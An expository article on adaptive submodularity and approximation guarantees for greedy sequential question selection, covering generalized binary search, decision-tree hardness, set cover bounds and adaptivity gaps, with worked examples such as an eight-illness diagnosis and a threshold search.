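# Adaptive submodularity and guarantees for greedy sequential query selection

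## Background: choosing questions one at a time

Sequential query selection is the task of finding an unknown fact by asking questions one at a time, where every question takes money, time or effort and each answer can influence the choice of the next question. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) gives three examples. A doctor orders tests until only one illness is possible, a biologist identifies a specimen by checking as few of its features as possible, and, in active learning, a program finds the correct classifier (a rule that labels data) among many candidates by looking up true labels, where each lookup counts as a question. Many methods for such tasks are greedy, meaning that they ask whichever question looks best right now and plan no further. Adaptive submodularity, a condition that Golovin and Krause introduced in *Adaptive Submodularity*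 (2010), explains why greedy methods can come provably close to the best possible plan.

### An example with eight illnesses

Suppose a patient has exactly one of eight illnesses, A to H, and a doctor can ask four yes/no questions. The illnesses are the hypotheses, and their probabilities before the doctor asks anything form the prior. The doctor also knows how a patient with each illness would answer, and the answers contain no errors.

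| Illness | Prior | Fever? | Rash? | Cough? | Recent travel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.20 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.15 | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.10 | yes | no | no | no |
| E | 0.10 | no | yes | yes | no |
| F | 0.05 | no | yes | no | no |
| G | 0.05 | no | no | yes | no |
| H | 0.05 | no | no | no | no |

The doctor asks about travel and the patient says no, which rules out A and B. The hypotheses that still fit every answer make up the version space, which has now shrunk from eight illnesses to six. Their prior probabilities add up to 0.50, so the doctor divides each by 0.50 to get the posterior probabilities, which sum to one. C rises from 0.15 to 0.30, D and E from 0.10 to 0.20, and F, G and H from 0.05 to 0.10. When answers are error-free, updating only deletes hypotheses and rescales the rest, so the odds between any two remaining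 hypotheses don't change.

A policy is a rule that picks the next question from the answers so far. One can draw it as a decision tree, with a question at each fork and a diagnosis at each tip:

```
Recent travel?
├─ yes: Cough?
│       ├─ yes: A
│       └─ no:  B
└─ no:  Fever?
        ├─ yes: Cough?
        │       ├─ yes: C
        │       └─ no:  D
        └─ no:  Rash?
                ├─ yes: Cough?
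                │       ├─ yes: E
                │       └─ no:  F
                └─ no:  Cough?
                        ├─ yes: G
                        └─ no:  H
```

Greedy selection produces this tree if the doctor scores each question by the total probability of the illnesses its answer is expected to eliminate, a rule called generalized binary search. If the illnesses that would give a "yes" have total probability *p*, a "yes" comes with probability *p* and eliminates 1 − *p*, while a "no" comes with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates *p*. The expected elimination is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for an even split. At the start, travel scores 0.50, cough 0.48, rash 0.455 and fever 0.375, so the doctor asks about travel first. The same calculation on each branch gives the rest of the tree, except that rash and cough tie after two "no" answers. When questions differ in cost, the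 greedy rule divides each score by the question's cost. If asking about travel cost twice as much as the other questions, its score would drop to 0.25 and the doctor would start with cough.

### Entropy and other measures of gain

Another common measure of a question's gain is its information gain, which is the Shannon entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain and three bits when eight are equally likely; for the prior in the table it is about 2.71 bits. Asking about travel gains exactly 1 bit, cough 0.97, rash 0.93 and fever 0.81. The expected entropy after a question is never higher than the entropy before it, but a particular answer can increase the entropy. This happens, for example, when a doctor who was 90% sure of one illness learns that the patient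 does not have it and is left with four equally likely alternatives.

For error-free yes/no questions, information gain and expected elimination always rank the questions in the same order, since both depend only on how close the split is to even. Other measures can rank them differently. *Precedence-Constrained Decision Trees and Coverings* (2026) mentions a count of pairs of hypotheses alongside the reduction in entropy. If the doctor ignores the prior and counts how many pairs of illnesses each question separates, the questions about fever, rash and cough each separate 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and the question about travel separates 2 × 6 = 12. Travel, the best question under the first two measures, is the worst under this one, so a guarantee for greedy selection has to specify which measure the method maximizes.

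### Two goals

A doctor may have a fixed number of questions or a fixed target. Golovin and Krause define a problem for each case, and a third in which a policy should make its gains as early as possible. When the number of questions is fixed, the aim is to gain as much as possible on average. With two questions, the tree above eliminates 74.5% of the prior probability on average, and an exhaustive check finds no better pair of steps.

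When the target is fixed, the aim is to reach it at the lowest cost. For a diagnosis, the target is usually certainty. The average cost of a policy is Σ *p*(*h*)*C*(*h*), where *p*(*h*) is the prior probability of hypothesis *h* and *C*(*h*) is the total cost of the questions the policy asks when *h* is true. The worst-case cost is the largest *C*(*h*). In the example, the doctor identifies A or B after two questions, C or D after three, and the remaining four illnesses after four, so the average is 0.50 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.75 questions. No yes/no questions could achieve a lower average with this prior, because 2.75 is also the average length of the shortest binary code for these eight outcomes.

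The tree's worst case, however, is four questions, which is not the best possible. A doctor who always asks about fever, rash and cough needs only three every time, and greedy selection by pairs leads to a three-question policy of this kind. Three yes/no answers have eight possible outcomes, one for each illness, so a policy that never exceeds three questions must also average three. The doctor therefore has to choose between a lower average and a lower worst case.

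### Why the best policy is out of reach

With four questions, one could compare all the trees. Suppose every path through a tree includes every question. There are *n* choices for the first question, and each of its two answers leads to a separate tree built from the other *n* − 1, so the number of trees satisfies *T*(*n*) = *n* · *T*(*n* − 1)². OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists 12 trees for three questions, 576 for four, 1,658,880 for five and 16,511,297,126,400 for six. *Aggregation Trees* (2024) derives the general product for *p* yes/no variables, *p*(*p* − 1)²(*p* − 2)⁴ and so on, as a lower bound on the number of trees up to a given depth.

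Dynamic programming avoids much of this repetition. The best way to continue depends only on the answers received so far, not their order, so one can solve each situation once, working backwards from the end. But with n yes/no questions, each either unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", there can be up to 3ⁿ situations, which is about 3.5 billion for twenty questions and 200 trillion for thirty. Not all of them can occur when there are few hypotheses, but Zhuo and Nagarajan still conclude that the exponential number of states makes this approach useless for efficient algorithms.

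An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. According to *Finding optimal measurement sequences for broken or constrained measuring devices* (2026), Garey first described identification procedures as binary decision trees in 1972, and Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size.

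Researchers therefore look for fast methods with a proven approximation factor, which limits how far the result can fall short of the best one. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define an α-approximation algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time and comes within a factor α of the optimum on every instance. When the aim is to maximise a value, α is at most 1, and a factor of 0.63 means the result is at least 63% of the best value. When the aim is to minimise a cost, α is at least 1, and a factor of 3 means the cost is at most three times the lowest possible. These guarantees hold even for the worst instance, and greedy selection may do far better on a typical one, as it did with the average cost of the eight illnesses.

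### Diminishing returns and two classical results

The first proofs for greedy methods addressed a simpler problem, choosing a good set without receiving any answers. For example, suppose a corridor has six rooms and three places for a sensor. Sensor L covers rooms 1 to 3, sensor M covers rooms 2 to 5, and sensor R covers rooms 4 to 6. Let *f*(*S*) be the number of rooms that a set *S* of sensors covers. L adds three rooms if it is installed first, but only room 1 if it is installed after M, because M already covers rooms 2 and 3.

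A set function with this property is submodular. Formally, whenever *A* is a subset of *B* and *x* is an element outside *B*,

*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*).

A function is monotone if adding an element never lowers its value. Coverage is both monotone and submodular. The joint entropy of a set of measurements is also submodular. Dutta and colleagues show that this holds for measurements with a joint normal distribution because conditioning on more measurements cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the next one.

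Greedy selection can still make a suboptimal choice in the corridor. With two sensors to place, it first picks M, which covers four rooms, and then L or R, which adds one more, for a total of five. Choosing L and R would cover six. In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that, for a monotone submodular function that is zero on the empty set, the greedy choice of *k* elements achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best *k* elements.

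The proof bounds how much each greedy step shrinks the gap between the best value and the value reached so far. Because the function is monotone, adding all *k* elements of the best set to the greedy set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of these elements separately sum to at least the whole gap, so one of them closes at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy method picks an element at least as good, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%. For two sensors the limit is 25%, and in the corridor example, with five rooms out of six, the remainder is one sixth, or about 17%. By the same inequality, a greedy method allowed 5*k* elements reaches more than 99% of the best value possible with *k*.

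In 1982, Wolsey studied the other goal, reaching a target with as few elements as possible. If the function has only whole-number values, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln *m* times as large as the smallest set that reaches the target, where *m* is the largest value of any single element. A slightly weaker bound follows from the shrinking gap. If the best set has *k* elements and the target is *Q*, the gap is below 1 after *k* ln *Q* steps, rounded up, and must be 0 because it is a whole number. With fractional values, the gap may keep shrinking without reaching 0, which is why Wolsey's bounds for general submodular functions are less satisfactory, as algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* explains. In the corridor example, *m* is 4, so the bound is about 2.4. The greedy method needs three sensors to cover all six rooms when two would be enough, a factor of 1.5.

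The logarithmic bound can still be weak. With a single element worth 1,000, it is almost 8, which would allow almost eight times the necessary number of blood tests. Other fast methods cannot guarantee much better, though. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, cites proofs that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on 1 − 1/*e* for coverage with a fixed budget, or on a factor of essentially ln *n* for covering all *n* elements.

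Both classical results concern sets chosen in advance, though they still apply under some uncertainty. If sensors may fail, the expected coverage of a set is an average of submodular functions and so is itself submodular. Golovin and Krause note that greedy selection then finds a good list of places for anyone willing to commit to them all before learning which sensors work. Someone who installs one sensor at a time can do better, because a sensor at L adds one room if M's sensor works and three if M's is broken.

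Questions have the same feature, which undermines the 1978 argument. At the start, the question about a rash eliminates an expected 45.5% of the probability. After a "yes" on travel it eliminates nothing, since A and B both cause a rash. After a "no" on travel and a "no" on fever it eliminates 48% of the remaining probability, more than at the start. As a share of the prior, however, the expected elimination on this path falls from 45.5% to 21% after the first answer and 12% after the second. Adaptive submodularity requires returns to diminish along every branch of a decision tree, and whether they do depends on how one measures the gain.

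## Error-free answers: generalized binary search, from the 1970s

Generalized binary search (GBS), the rule used to choose the questions about the eight illnesses, is the most thoroughly studied greedy method for error-free answers. According to Zhuo and Nagarajan, Garey and Graham analysed it for yes/no questions in 1974, but only on special instances. Proofs that cover every instance began to appear in 1999.

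### An example with six questions

As with the illnesses, GBS keeps asking the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, until one hypothesis is left.

*Cost-Effective Algorithms for Average-Case Interactive Graph Search* (Cong, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to a task in which workers label photographs of vehicles. Of every 100 photographs, 40 show a Nissan Maxima, 40 a Nissan Sentra, 8 another Nissan, 4 a Honda, 4 a Mercedes or some other car, and 4 a vehicle that is not a car. The questions, such as "Is this a Nissan?" or "Is this a car?", all cost the same.

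GBS first asks "Is this a Maxima?", which splits the photographs 40 to 60, more evenly than "Is this a Nissan?", which splits them 88 to 12. Asking about the Sentra would do equally well. After a "no", 60 photographs remain, and GBS asks about the Sentra because that splits them 40 to 20, while asking about Nissans splits them 48 to 12. It continues with Nissan, car, Honda and Mercedes. GBS needs 2.04 questions on average, which again matches the shortest binary code and so is the best possible, but it takes six questions to identify a Mercedes. The plan with the best worst case starts with "Is this a Nissan?" and never needs more than four questions, but it averages 2.60.

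### Even splits and information gain

An answer gives as much information about the hypothesis as the hypothesis gives about the answer. If each hypothesis determines the answer, knowing the hypothesis leaves no uncertainty about the answer, so the information gain is the answer's entropy. For a yes/no question, this entropy and the expected elimination are both largest for an even split and fall symmetrically on either side, so they rank such questions in the same order.

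When questions have more than two possible answers, choosing the one that eliminates the most probability on average can differ from choosing the one that yields the most information. A question with two equally likely answers eliminates more probability on average than one whose four answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 (0.50 against 0.48), but it yields less information (1 bit against 1.36). In *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) list three definitions of "greedy" that agree for two answers but can disagree for more, so a bound proved for one definition doesn't automatically apply to the others.

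Unequal costs can also make the two criteria favor different questions, even when all the questions are yes/no. Suppose an even split costs 2 and a 12-to-88 split costs 1. Per unit of cost, the even split eliminates more probability (0.25 against 0.21), but the lopsided one yields more information (0.53 bits against 0.50). And if the hypotheses don't determine the answers, an even split may be worthless, as when the answer is decided by a coin toss.

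### Why a logarithm is unavoidable

GBS found a best tree for the photographs, but Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 result means that no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP. It is also NP-hard to approximate the best tree to within a factor that grows more slowly than log *n*, where *n* is the number of hypotheses, a result that *Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments* (2020) credits to Chakaravarthy and colleagues (2007).

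Building a good decision tree can require solving a covering problem. Suppose a device is very probably sound, and each test can rule out some of its possible faults. To confirm that it is sound, a technician needs tests that together rule out every fault, and finding the smallest such set of tests is the set cover problem. A method that built near-optimal trees would also find near-optimal covers, so the logarithmic limit for covering applies to trees too.

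This argument relies on a few hypotheses being much more likely than the rest. When all hypotheses are equally likely, Chakaravarthy and colleagues could rule out only factors below 4. Cong and colleagues show that if the categories form a tree, as the vehicles do, GBS stays within a factor of (1 + √5)/2, about 1.62, of the best average, although finding the best policy remains NP-hard.

### Rare hypotheses and the rounded prior

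In 1999 Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom proved the first logarithmic upper bound, for yes/no questions of equal cost. Their method raises very small prior probabilities before applying GBS. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, showed that without this step, GBS can average at least *n*/2 questions on 2*n* + 1 hypotheses when the best tree needs fewer than three.

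A device with 20 components illustrates the problem. The device works with probability 1/2. Otherwise exactly one component has failed, and the fault is equally likely to be a short circuit or a break. The probability of failure is 1/4 for component 1, 1/8 for component 2, and so on, halving through component 19. Component 20 is as likely to have failed as component 19. A technician can ask whether a particular component has failed, whether there is a short circuit anywhere, or whether there is a break anywhere.

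One plan is to ask about short circuits and then about breaks. It confirms a sound device in two questions and averages about 2.75. But component 1 accounts for a quarter of the probability, as much as all the short circuits combined. If GBS breaks such ties by choosing the component question, it asks about components 1 to 20 in order. It then needs 20 questions for a sound device and about 11.5 on average. A slight change in the prior would produce the same order without ties.

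Li and colleagues describe a simple version of the remedy, which raises every probability below 1/(*n* − 1)² to that value, rescales, and runs the greedy rule on the new prior. No sensible tree has more than *n* − 1 questions on any path, so *n* small increases of this size change the average number of questions for any tree by at most one. With 41 hypotheses, the minimum probability before rescaling is 1/1,600. The rarest short circuits and breaks had probabilities as low as one in two million, and raising them to this minimum increases the total for short circuits from 0.250 to about 0.257 before rescaling. This exceeds the figure for component 1, so GBS follows the technician's plan. Chakaravarthy and colleagues proved a factor of 2(1 + 3 ln *n*) for a similar rounding, in which each probability becomes a whole number between 1 and *n*².

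### Dasgupta's bound for plain GBS

Dasgupta proved that GBS without rounding needs at most 4 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) times the best average number of questions, where *p*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest prior probability. For *n* equally likely hypotheses, the bound is 4 ln *n*. For the device, the bound is about 58, but the actual factor is 4.2.

The proof scores a question by how much prior probability it eliminates on average, without rescaling the probabilities after each answer. If the version space *S* splits into *S*⁺ and *S*⁻, this score, called shrinkage, is 2π(*S*⁺)π(*S*⁻)/π(*S*), where π is the prior. Dasgupta needed a score that never rises as the version space gets smaller, which excludes some natural measures based on entropy. Golovin and Krause later made this property of shrinkage the basis of adaptive submodularity.

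Suppose no question shrinks the version space by more than Δ. Any policy then needs about π(*S*)/Δ questions to reach a single hypothesis, because it must eliminate almost all of π(*S*) in steps of at most Δ. The exact lower bound has an extra factor 1 − Σ π_S(*h*)², where π_S is the rescaled prior, because little needs eliminating when one hypothesis already has most of the probability. So if some tree finishes quickly, some question must have a large shrinkage, and GBS chooses a question with at least as large a shrinkage. Applying this to each subtree in turn gives the logarithm.

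The argument fails when one hypothesis has more than half of the probability, because every available question may then eliminate very little. Here Dasgupta shows that GBS either confirms or rejects the leading hypothesis within roughly the number of questions the best tree would need to confirm it. If GBS rejects it, the version space has lost a large share of its probability.

Equal priors don't make GBS optimal either. Li and colleagues generalise another of Dasgupta's examples, in which the hypotheses fill a grid. With 100 columns and 2²⁰ rows, there are about 100 million equally likely hypotheses. A good plan first finds the column by asking about one column at a time, which takes about 50 questions on average. It then finds the row with 20 questions that each reveal one binary digit of the row number, but only work once the column is known. GBS looks for the row first, because the questions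 also include blocks of rows that contain slightly more than 1% of the rows still possible, while a column contains exactly 1% of the hypotheses. Cutting the rows to fewer than 100 takes over 94 questions on average, and GBS must still find the column, so it needs more than 140 questions in total, against about 70 for the good plan. GBS looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't account for how much more useful later questions become once the column is known.

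### Questions with different costs

Labeling a long document costs more than labeling a short one, and an expert's opinion costs more than a blood test. To account for such differences, Guillory and Bilmes (2009), in *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs*, divide each question's shrinkage by its cost. They also allow a question to have any number of possible answers. Their factor is 12 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ), which doesn't depend on the costs, however much they vary.

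The case of a leading hypothesis is harder to handle when questions can have more than two answers. With two answers, the question with the largest shrinkage also eliminates the most rivals of the leader, but with more answers it may not, because separating the rivals from one another also increases shrinkage. Guillory and Bilmes prove that this question still eliminates at least half as much of the rivals' probability per unit of cost as any other question, which is enough for the proof.

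Rounding the prior causes a new difficulty here, because a rare hypothesis may need a very expensive test, and raising its probability can then change the average cost by much more than one question. Guillory and Bilmes could therefore remove their factor's dependence on the prior only by making it depend on the ratio of the highest to the lowest cost. Gupta, Nagarajan and Ravi removed both dependencies in 2010, but with an algorithm that Golovin and Krause describe as more complex than adaptive greedy selection. For equally likely hypotheses and yes/no questions, Adler and Heeringa had a much smaller factor, about ln *n* for any costs, with what Zhuo and Nagarajan call a simple proof.

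### When about log *n* questions are enough

All these factors compare GBS with the best policy, which may also need many questions. If each question tests only one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, even the best policy takes about 500 questions on average. At the other extreme, Dasgupta considers points on a line that are negative up to an unknown threshold and positive beyond it. Binary search finds the threshold among 1,000 positions in at most ten questions.

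*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions under which GBS always needs only a constant times log *n* questions. The first is that the questions are "*k*-neighborly", meaning that a chain of neighbours connects any two questions, where two questions are neighbours if at most *k* hypotheses answer them differently. The second is that the coherence parameter *c*\* should be well below 1. To define *c*\*, answers are coded as +1 and −1 and questions are drawn at random, which gives each hypothesis an average answer. *c*\* is the largest distance of any hypothesis's average from zero, when the question probabilities are chosen to make that largest distance as small as possible.

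Low coherence ensures that either some question splits the remaining hypotheses reasonably well, or most of them give "yes" on one question and most give "no" on another. In the second case, the majority answer must change somewhere along a chain of questions linking those two. Since the answers of at most *k* hypotheses change at each step, some question in the chain must split the hypotheses fairly evenly. Nowak's bound is log *n* / log(1/λ) questions, rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + *c*\*)/2 and (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2).

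For the threshold, adjacent questions differ on one hypothesis, so *k* = 1. If the list includes the trivial questions at the two ends of the line, an equal mixture of them gives *c*\* = 0. The bound for 1,000 hypotheses is then 18 questions. When every question singles out one hypothesis, *k* is only 2, but *c*\* is 0.998 and the bound is about 6,900, which is useless because 999 questions always suffice. Both conditions are necessary for a good bound, and the limit on *k* can be hard to meet. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives several examples in which *k* grows at least as fast as √*n*. It replaces the limit on *k* with the weaker requirement that other questions can split the hypotheses on which two neighbours disagree.

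### Sharper bounds since 2019

For equally likely hypotheses and equally weighted yes/no questions, Li and colleagues proved that GBS asks on average at most 6 log *n* / log OPT times as many questions as the best strategy, whose average is OPT. This factor shrinks as the problem gets harder. For example, it is 12 for any *n* if OPT is √*n*. Since OPT is at least log₂ *n*, the factor is at most of order log *n* / log log *n*, as Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom had conjectured. The grid example shows that this order can't be improved for GBS.

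Their proof calculates the greedy tree's average number of queries by adding up the probabilities of reaching each fork. Forks with a reasonably even split each provide a minimum amount of information, and the answers can provide only log₂ *n* bits in total, which limits how many queries these forks add to the average. The other forks lie on chains where most of the hypotheses always give the same answer. On each chain, GBS behaves like the greedy method for covering elements as early as possible on average, which is known to be within a factor of 4 of the optimum.

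Li and colleagues also combine GBS with exhaustive search. For any α between 0 and 1, they reach a factor of about 9/α in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power *n*^α. The combined algorithm is too slow for large problems, but it implies that achieving a factor that grows with *n* is not NP-hard for equal priors, under the widely used assumption that certain logic problems require exponential time. In October 2026 Szyfelbein still listed equal priors as the one setting without a logarithmic hardness result.

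For arbitrary priors, costs and numbers of answers, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) achieve a factor of 8(1 + ln *n*) with a greedy rule that maximises the expected number of hypotheses eliminated per unit of cost, rather than their total probability. The prior still determines how likely each answer is, but every eliminated hypothesis counts equally, however rare. In the device example, asking about component 1 eliminates 39 of the 41 hypotheses with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4, an average of 11.25. Asking about short circuits eliminates 20.25 on average, so this rule chooses the better plan without any rounding. Zhuo and Nagarajan estimate that earlier methods with a logarithmic factor in this general setting had constants over 100.

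Szyfelbein's algorithm (2026) limits both the average and the worst-case cost. It allows any question costs, but the limit on the average assumes equally likely hypotheses. At each stage, the algorithm looks for a low-cost group of questions that together split up the version space, rather than the best single question. Finding the lowest-cost group that leaves no piece with more than half of the hypotheses is hard, so the algorithm uses a known approximation method to separate as many pairs of hypotheses as possible. This guarantees that each piece contains at most 83% of the hypotheses, at no more than the cost of that lowest-cost group. The algorithm asks questions from the group until the version space has shrunk to at most 83% of its size, then starts again with what remains.

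Each round takes at most as many queries as the optimal tree's worst case, because the optimal tree must also reduce the hypotheses to fewer than half along the path that keeps the most of them at each query. Each round also takes at most twice the optimal average, because at least half of the hypotheses share that path. There are at most 3.65 log₂ *n* rounds, so the worst case is within a factor of 3.65 log₂ *n* of optimal, and the average is within a factor of 7.3 log₂ *n*.

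### What the factors mean for 1,000 hypotheses

The table gives the bounds for 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. One of them, a factor of 4 ln *n*, follows from a more general theorem in Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*. The value for Li and colleagues' bound is calculated assuming that the best policy averages ten questions, about the minimum possible.

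| Result | Prior | Answers | Costs | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Heeringa | equal | two | any | ln *n* | 7 |
| Li and colleagues | equal | two | equal | 6 log *n* / log OPT | 18 |
| Dasgupta | any | two | equal | 4 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) | 28 |
| Al-Thani and colleagues | equal | any | any | 4 ln *n* | 28 |
| Chakaravarthy and colleagues, rounded prior | any | two | equal | 2(1 + 3 ln *n*) | 43 |
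| Zhuo and Nagarajan | any | any | any | 8(1 + ln *n*) | 63 |
| Guillory and Bilmes | any | any | any | 12 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) | 83 |
| Szyfelbein, worst case | any | any | any | 3.65 log₂ *n* | 36 |
| Szyfelbein, average | equal | any | any | 7.3 log₂ *n* | 73 |

The newest bound, from Li and colleagues, has a factor that grows more slowly than ln *n*, but at this size Adler and Heeringa's factor is smaller unless the best policy needs more than about 400 questions. Adler and Heeringa's bound guarantees that GBS averages at most about 70 questions when the best policy averages ten. A factor of 63 would allow 630, which is no guarantee, since any policy that eliminates at least one hypothesis per question averages about 500 or fewer. The formula that gives 63 is more informative for larger problems. With a million equally likely hypotheses and a best average of 20 questions, it allows about 2,400,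 while careless questioning could average 500,000.

A practitioner can use such a number to rule out very poor performance and to compare how different methods scale. It doesn't predict how many questions a particular questionnaire will take, and a method with a factor of 28 won't necessarily do better in practice than one with a factor of 63. All the factors also assume a correct prior, error-free answers and a need to identify the exact hypothesis. Because of that last assumption, a doctor who only has to choose a treatment may waste questions distinguishing illnesses that call for the same one.

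For yes/no questions of equal cost, one can check more directly by simulating GBS for every hypothesis, computing its average number of questions, and dividing by the average length of the shortest binary code for the prior. No policy can average fewer questions than that length, so the ratio limits how many times more questions GBS asks on average than the best policy. Al-Thani and colleagues compared their greedy algorithm with lower bounds of this kind on real-world instances and found that it performed very well. The ratio is exactly 1 for the vehicle photographs. For the device with 20 components it is 11.5/2.5, or 4.6, which is a clear reason to try the rounded prior or to count hypotheses instead.

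## Fixed questionnaires compared with adaptive ones, from 2009

Waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is slow when a laboratory takes days to return a result, and impossible when a survey goes out by post. A questionnaire written in advance avoids this problem. For the eight illnesses, a doctor who always asks about travel, cough, fever and rash in that order, and stops when only one illness is left, asks an average of 2.75 questions, the same as with the best decision tree.

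The adaptivity gap measures how much a fixed questionnaire can lose compared with an adaptive one. For a fixed number of picks, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, define it as the largest ratio, over all problems of a given kind, of the best adaptive policy's expected value to that of the best set chosen in advance. When the target is fixed instead, the gap is the cost of the best fixed list divided by that of the best adaptive policy. In both cases, a gap of 1 means that adapting never helps.

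### A threshold among 1,024 positions

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 1,024 positions, and each question asks whether it lies beyond a particular position. Binary search finds it in 10 questions, but a fixed list needs 1,023 to guarantee the answer. Only one question distinguishes each pair of neighbouring positions, such as "Is it beyond position 500?" for positions 500 and 501, so the list can't omit any question. If questioning stops once the answer is known, going through the positions in order from one end takes about 512 questions on average, and no other fixed order does better.

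The size of this gap depends on which questions are available. If one could ask for each binary digit of the position, ten questions written in advance would be enough, because each answer halves the remaining candidates whatever the other answers are.

The advantage of adapting also depends on the goal. Ten evenly spaced threshold questions divide the positions into 11 blocks of about 93 and eliminate 91% of the prior probability. Binary search eliminates 99.9% with ten questions, so by this measure adapting is only 1.1 times as good. Nearly all of the other 1,013 questions on the fixed list serve to narrow one block to one position.

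### When outcomes are independent

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh studied items whose outcomes are independent, such as sensors that fail for unrelated reasons. For a fixed number of picks and a value that is monotone and submodular, they proved that the adaptivity gap is exactly *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, so the best set chosen in advance always achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive policy's value.

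Their worst-case example works like a telephone survey. A team wants to reach 100 households and can make 10,000 calls, each with a 1% chance of an answer regardless of earlier calls. The best fixed schedule calls every household 100 times and reaches about 63 of them, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.634. A team that stops calling a household once it answers reaches about 96, which is 1.5 times as many. With *m* households, *m*² calls and a 1/*m* chance of an answer, this ratio approaches 1.58 as *m* grows.

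To prove that this is the worst case, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh take the best adaptive policy and keep only the probability *y*ᵢ that it picks each item *i*. A fixed plan can imitate the policy by including each item independently with probability *y*ᵢ. Suppose such a plan is built gradually over one unit of time, with item *i* arriving at random moments at an average rate of *y*ᵢ. Adding everything the adaptive policy picks would raise the plan's value from its current level *v* to at least *V*, the value of the adaptive policy. By diminishing returns, the items' separate gains, each weighted by *y*ᵢ, therefore sum to at least *V* − *v*, and the plan's expected value grows at least at that rate. After one unit of time, at most 1/*e* of the original gap remains, as in the 1978 proof for sets.

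Two steps remain. First, an item that turns up at rate *y*ᵢ appears at least once with probability 1 − exp(−*y*ᵢ), which is at most *y*ᵢ, so including items independently with probability *y*ᵢ does at least as well. Second, a rounding procedure converts these probabilities into a definite set of the permitted size without lowering the expected value.

The weighting by *y*ᵢ is justified because the items' outcomes are independent. The adaptive policy may pick an item only after certain earlier outcomes, but if those outcomes carry no information about the item, it is no more likely to turn out well than if the policy had picked it without seeing them.

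The result also requires that picking more items never lowers the value, which fails when the cost of each attempt is subtracted. Suppose a single success is worth 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and costs 0.0948. The best fixed plan makes one attempt and earns about 0.005 on average. An adaptive plan that keeps trying until the first success earns about 0.052, ten times as much. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the ratio in such examples can be arbitrarily large.

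Unequal costs under a fixed budget widen the gap less. Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin (2015), in *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization*, prove that for items with two possible outcomes the gap is at most 1/τ, where τ is the smallest probability of any outcome. They turn a decision tree into a fixed list, working from the bottom up. At each fork they replace one of the two continuations with the other, choosing the replacement that loses less. This loses at most a fraction 1 − τ of the expected value that the item at the fork adds. If every item's two outcomes are equally likely, the gap is at most 2.

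Bradač, Singla and Zuzic proved in 2019 that a limit of 2 also holds for any probabilities and a wide range of constraints. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Nearly Submodular Structure* (Tang and Yuan, 2019) extends this result to objectives that stay between ε and 1/ε times a submodular function. For these objectives, a fixed plan achieves at least ε²/2 of the adaptive value, which is about 40% for ε = 0.9.

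Hellerstein and colleagues also compare greedy adaptive selection with a planner who knows every outcome before picking anything. With a fixed number of picks, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − exp(−τ) of the planner's value, which is 39% when τ is 0.5 but less than 10% when τ is 0.1. No policy can guarantee a fraction better than τ. For example, if each of a large number of boxes contains a prize with probability 0.1 and only one box may be opened, the planner almost always gets a prize, while anyone else gets one 10% of the time. The best adaptive policy is a fairer standard because it also has to discover the outcomes.

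### Correlated answers

When outcomes are independent, an answer can reveal how much is left to gain, but not which remaining items will turn out well. When the survey team reaches a household, it learns nothing about who will pick up next. When outcomes are correlated, one answer can reveal the best item to pick next.

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an example that amounts to 100 boxes, one of them holding a prize, and a note with that box's number. With two picks, an adaptive policy reads the note, then opens the right box and always gets the prize. The best fixed plan opens two boxes and gets the prize 2% of the time, so the gap is a factor of 50. For *n* boxes it is at least *n*/2. The value of a set here is the sum of what its items contain, so the gap comes entirely from correlation between the items.

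Answers to questions about a hidden fact are usually correlated in this way, because the same hypothesis determines them all. The 63% guarantee for fixed sets therefore doesn't apply to most diagnosis or active learning problems.

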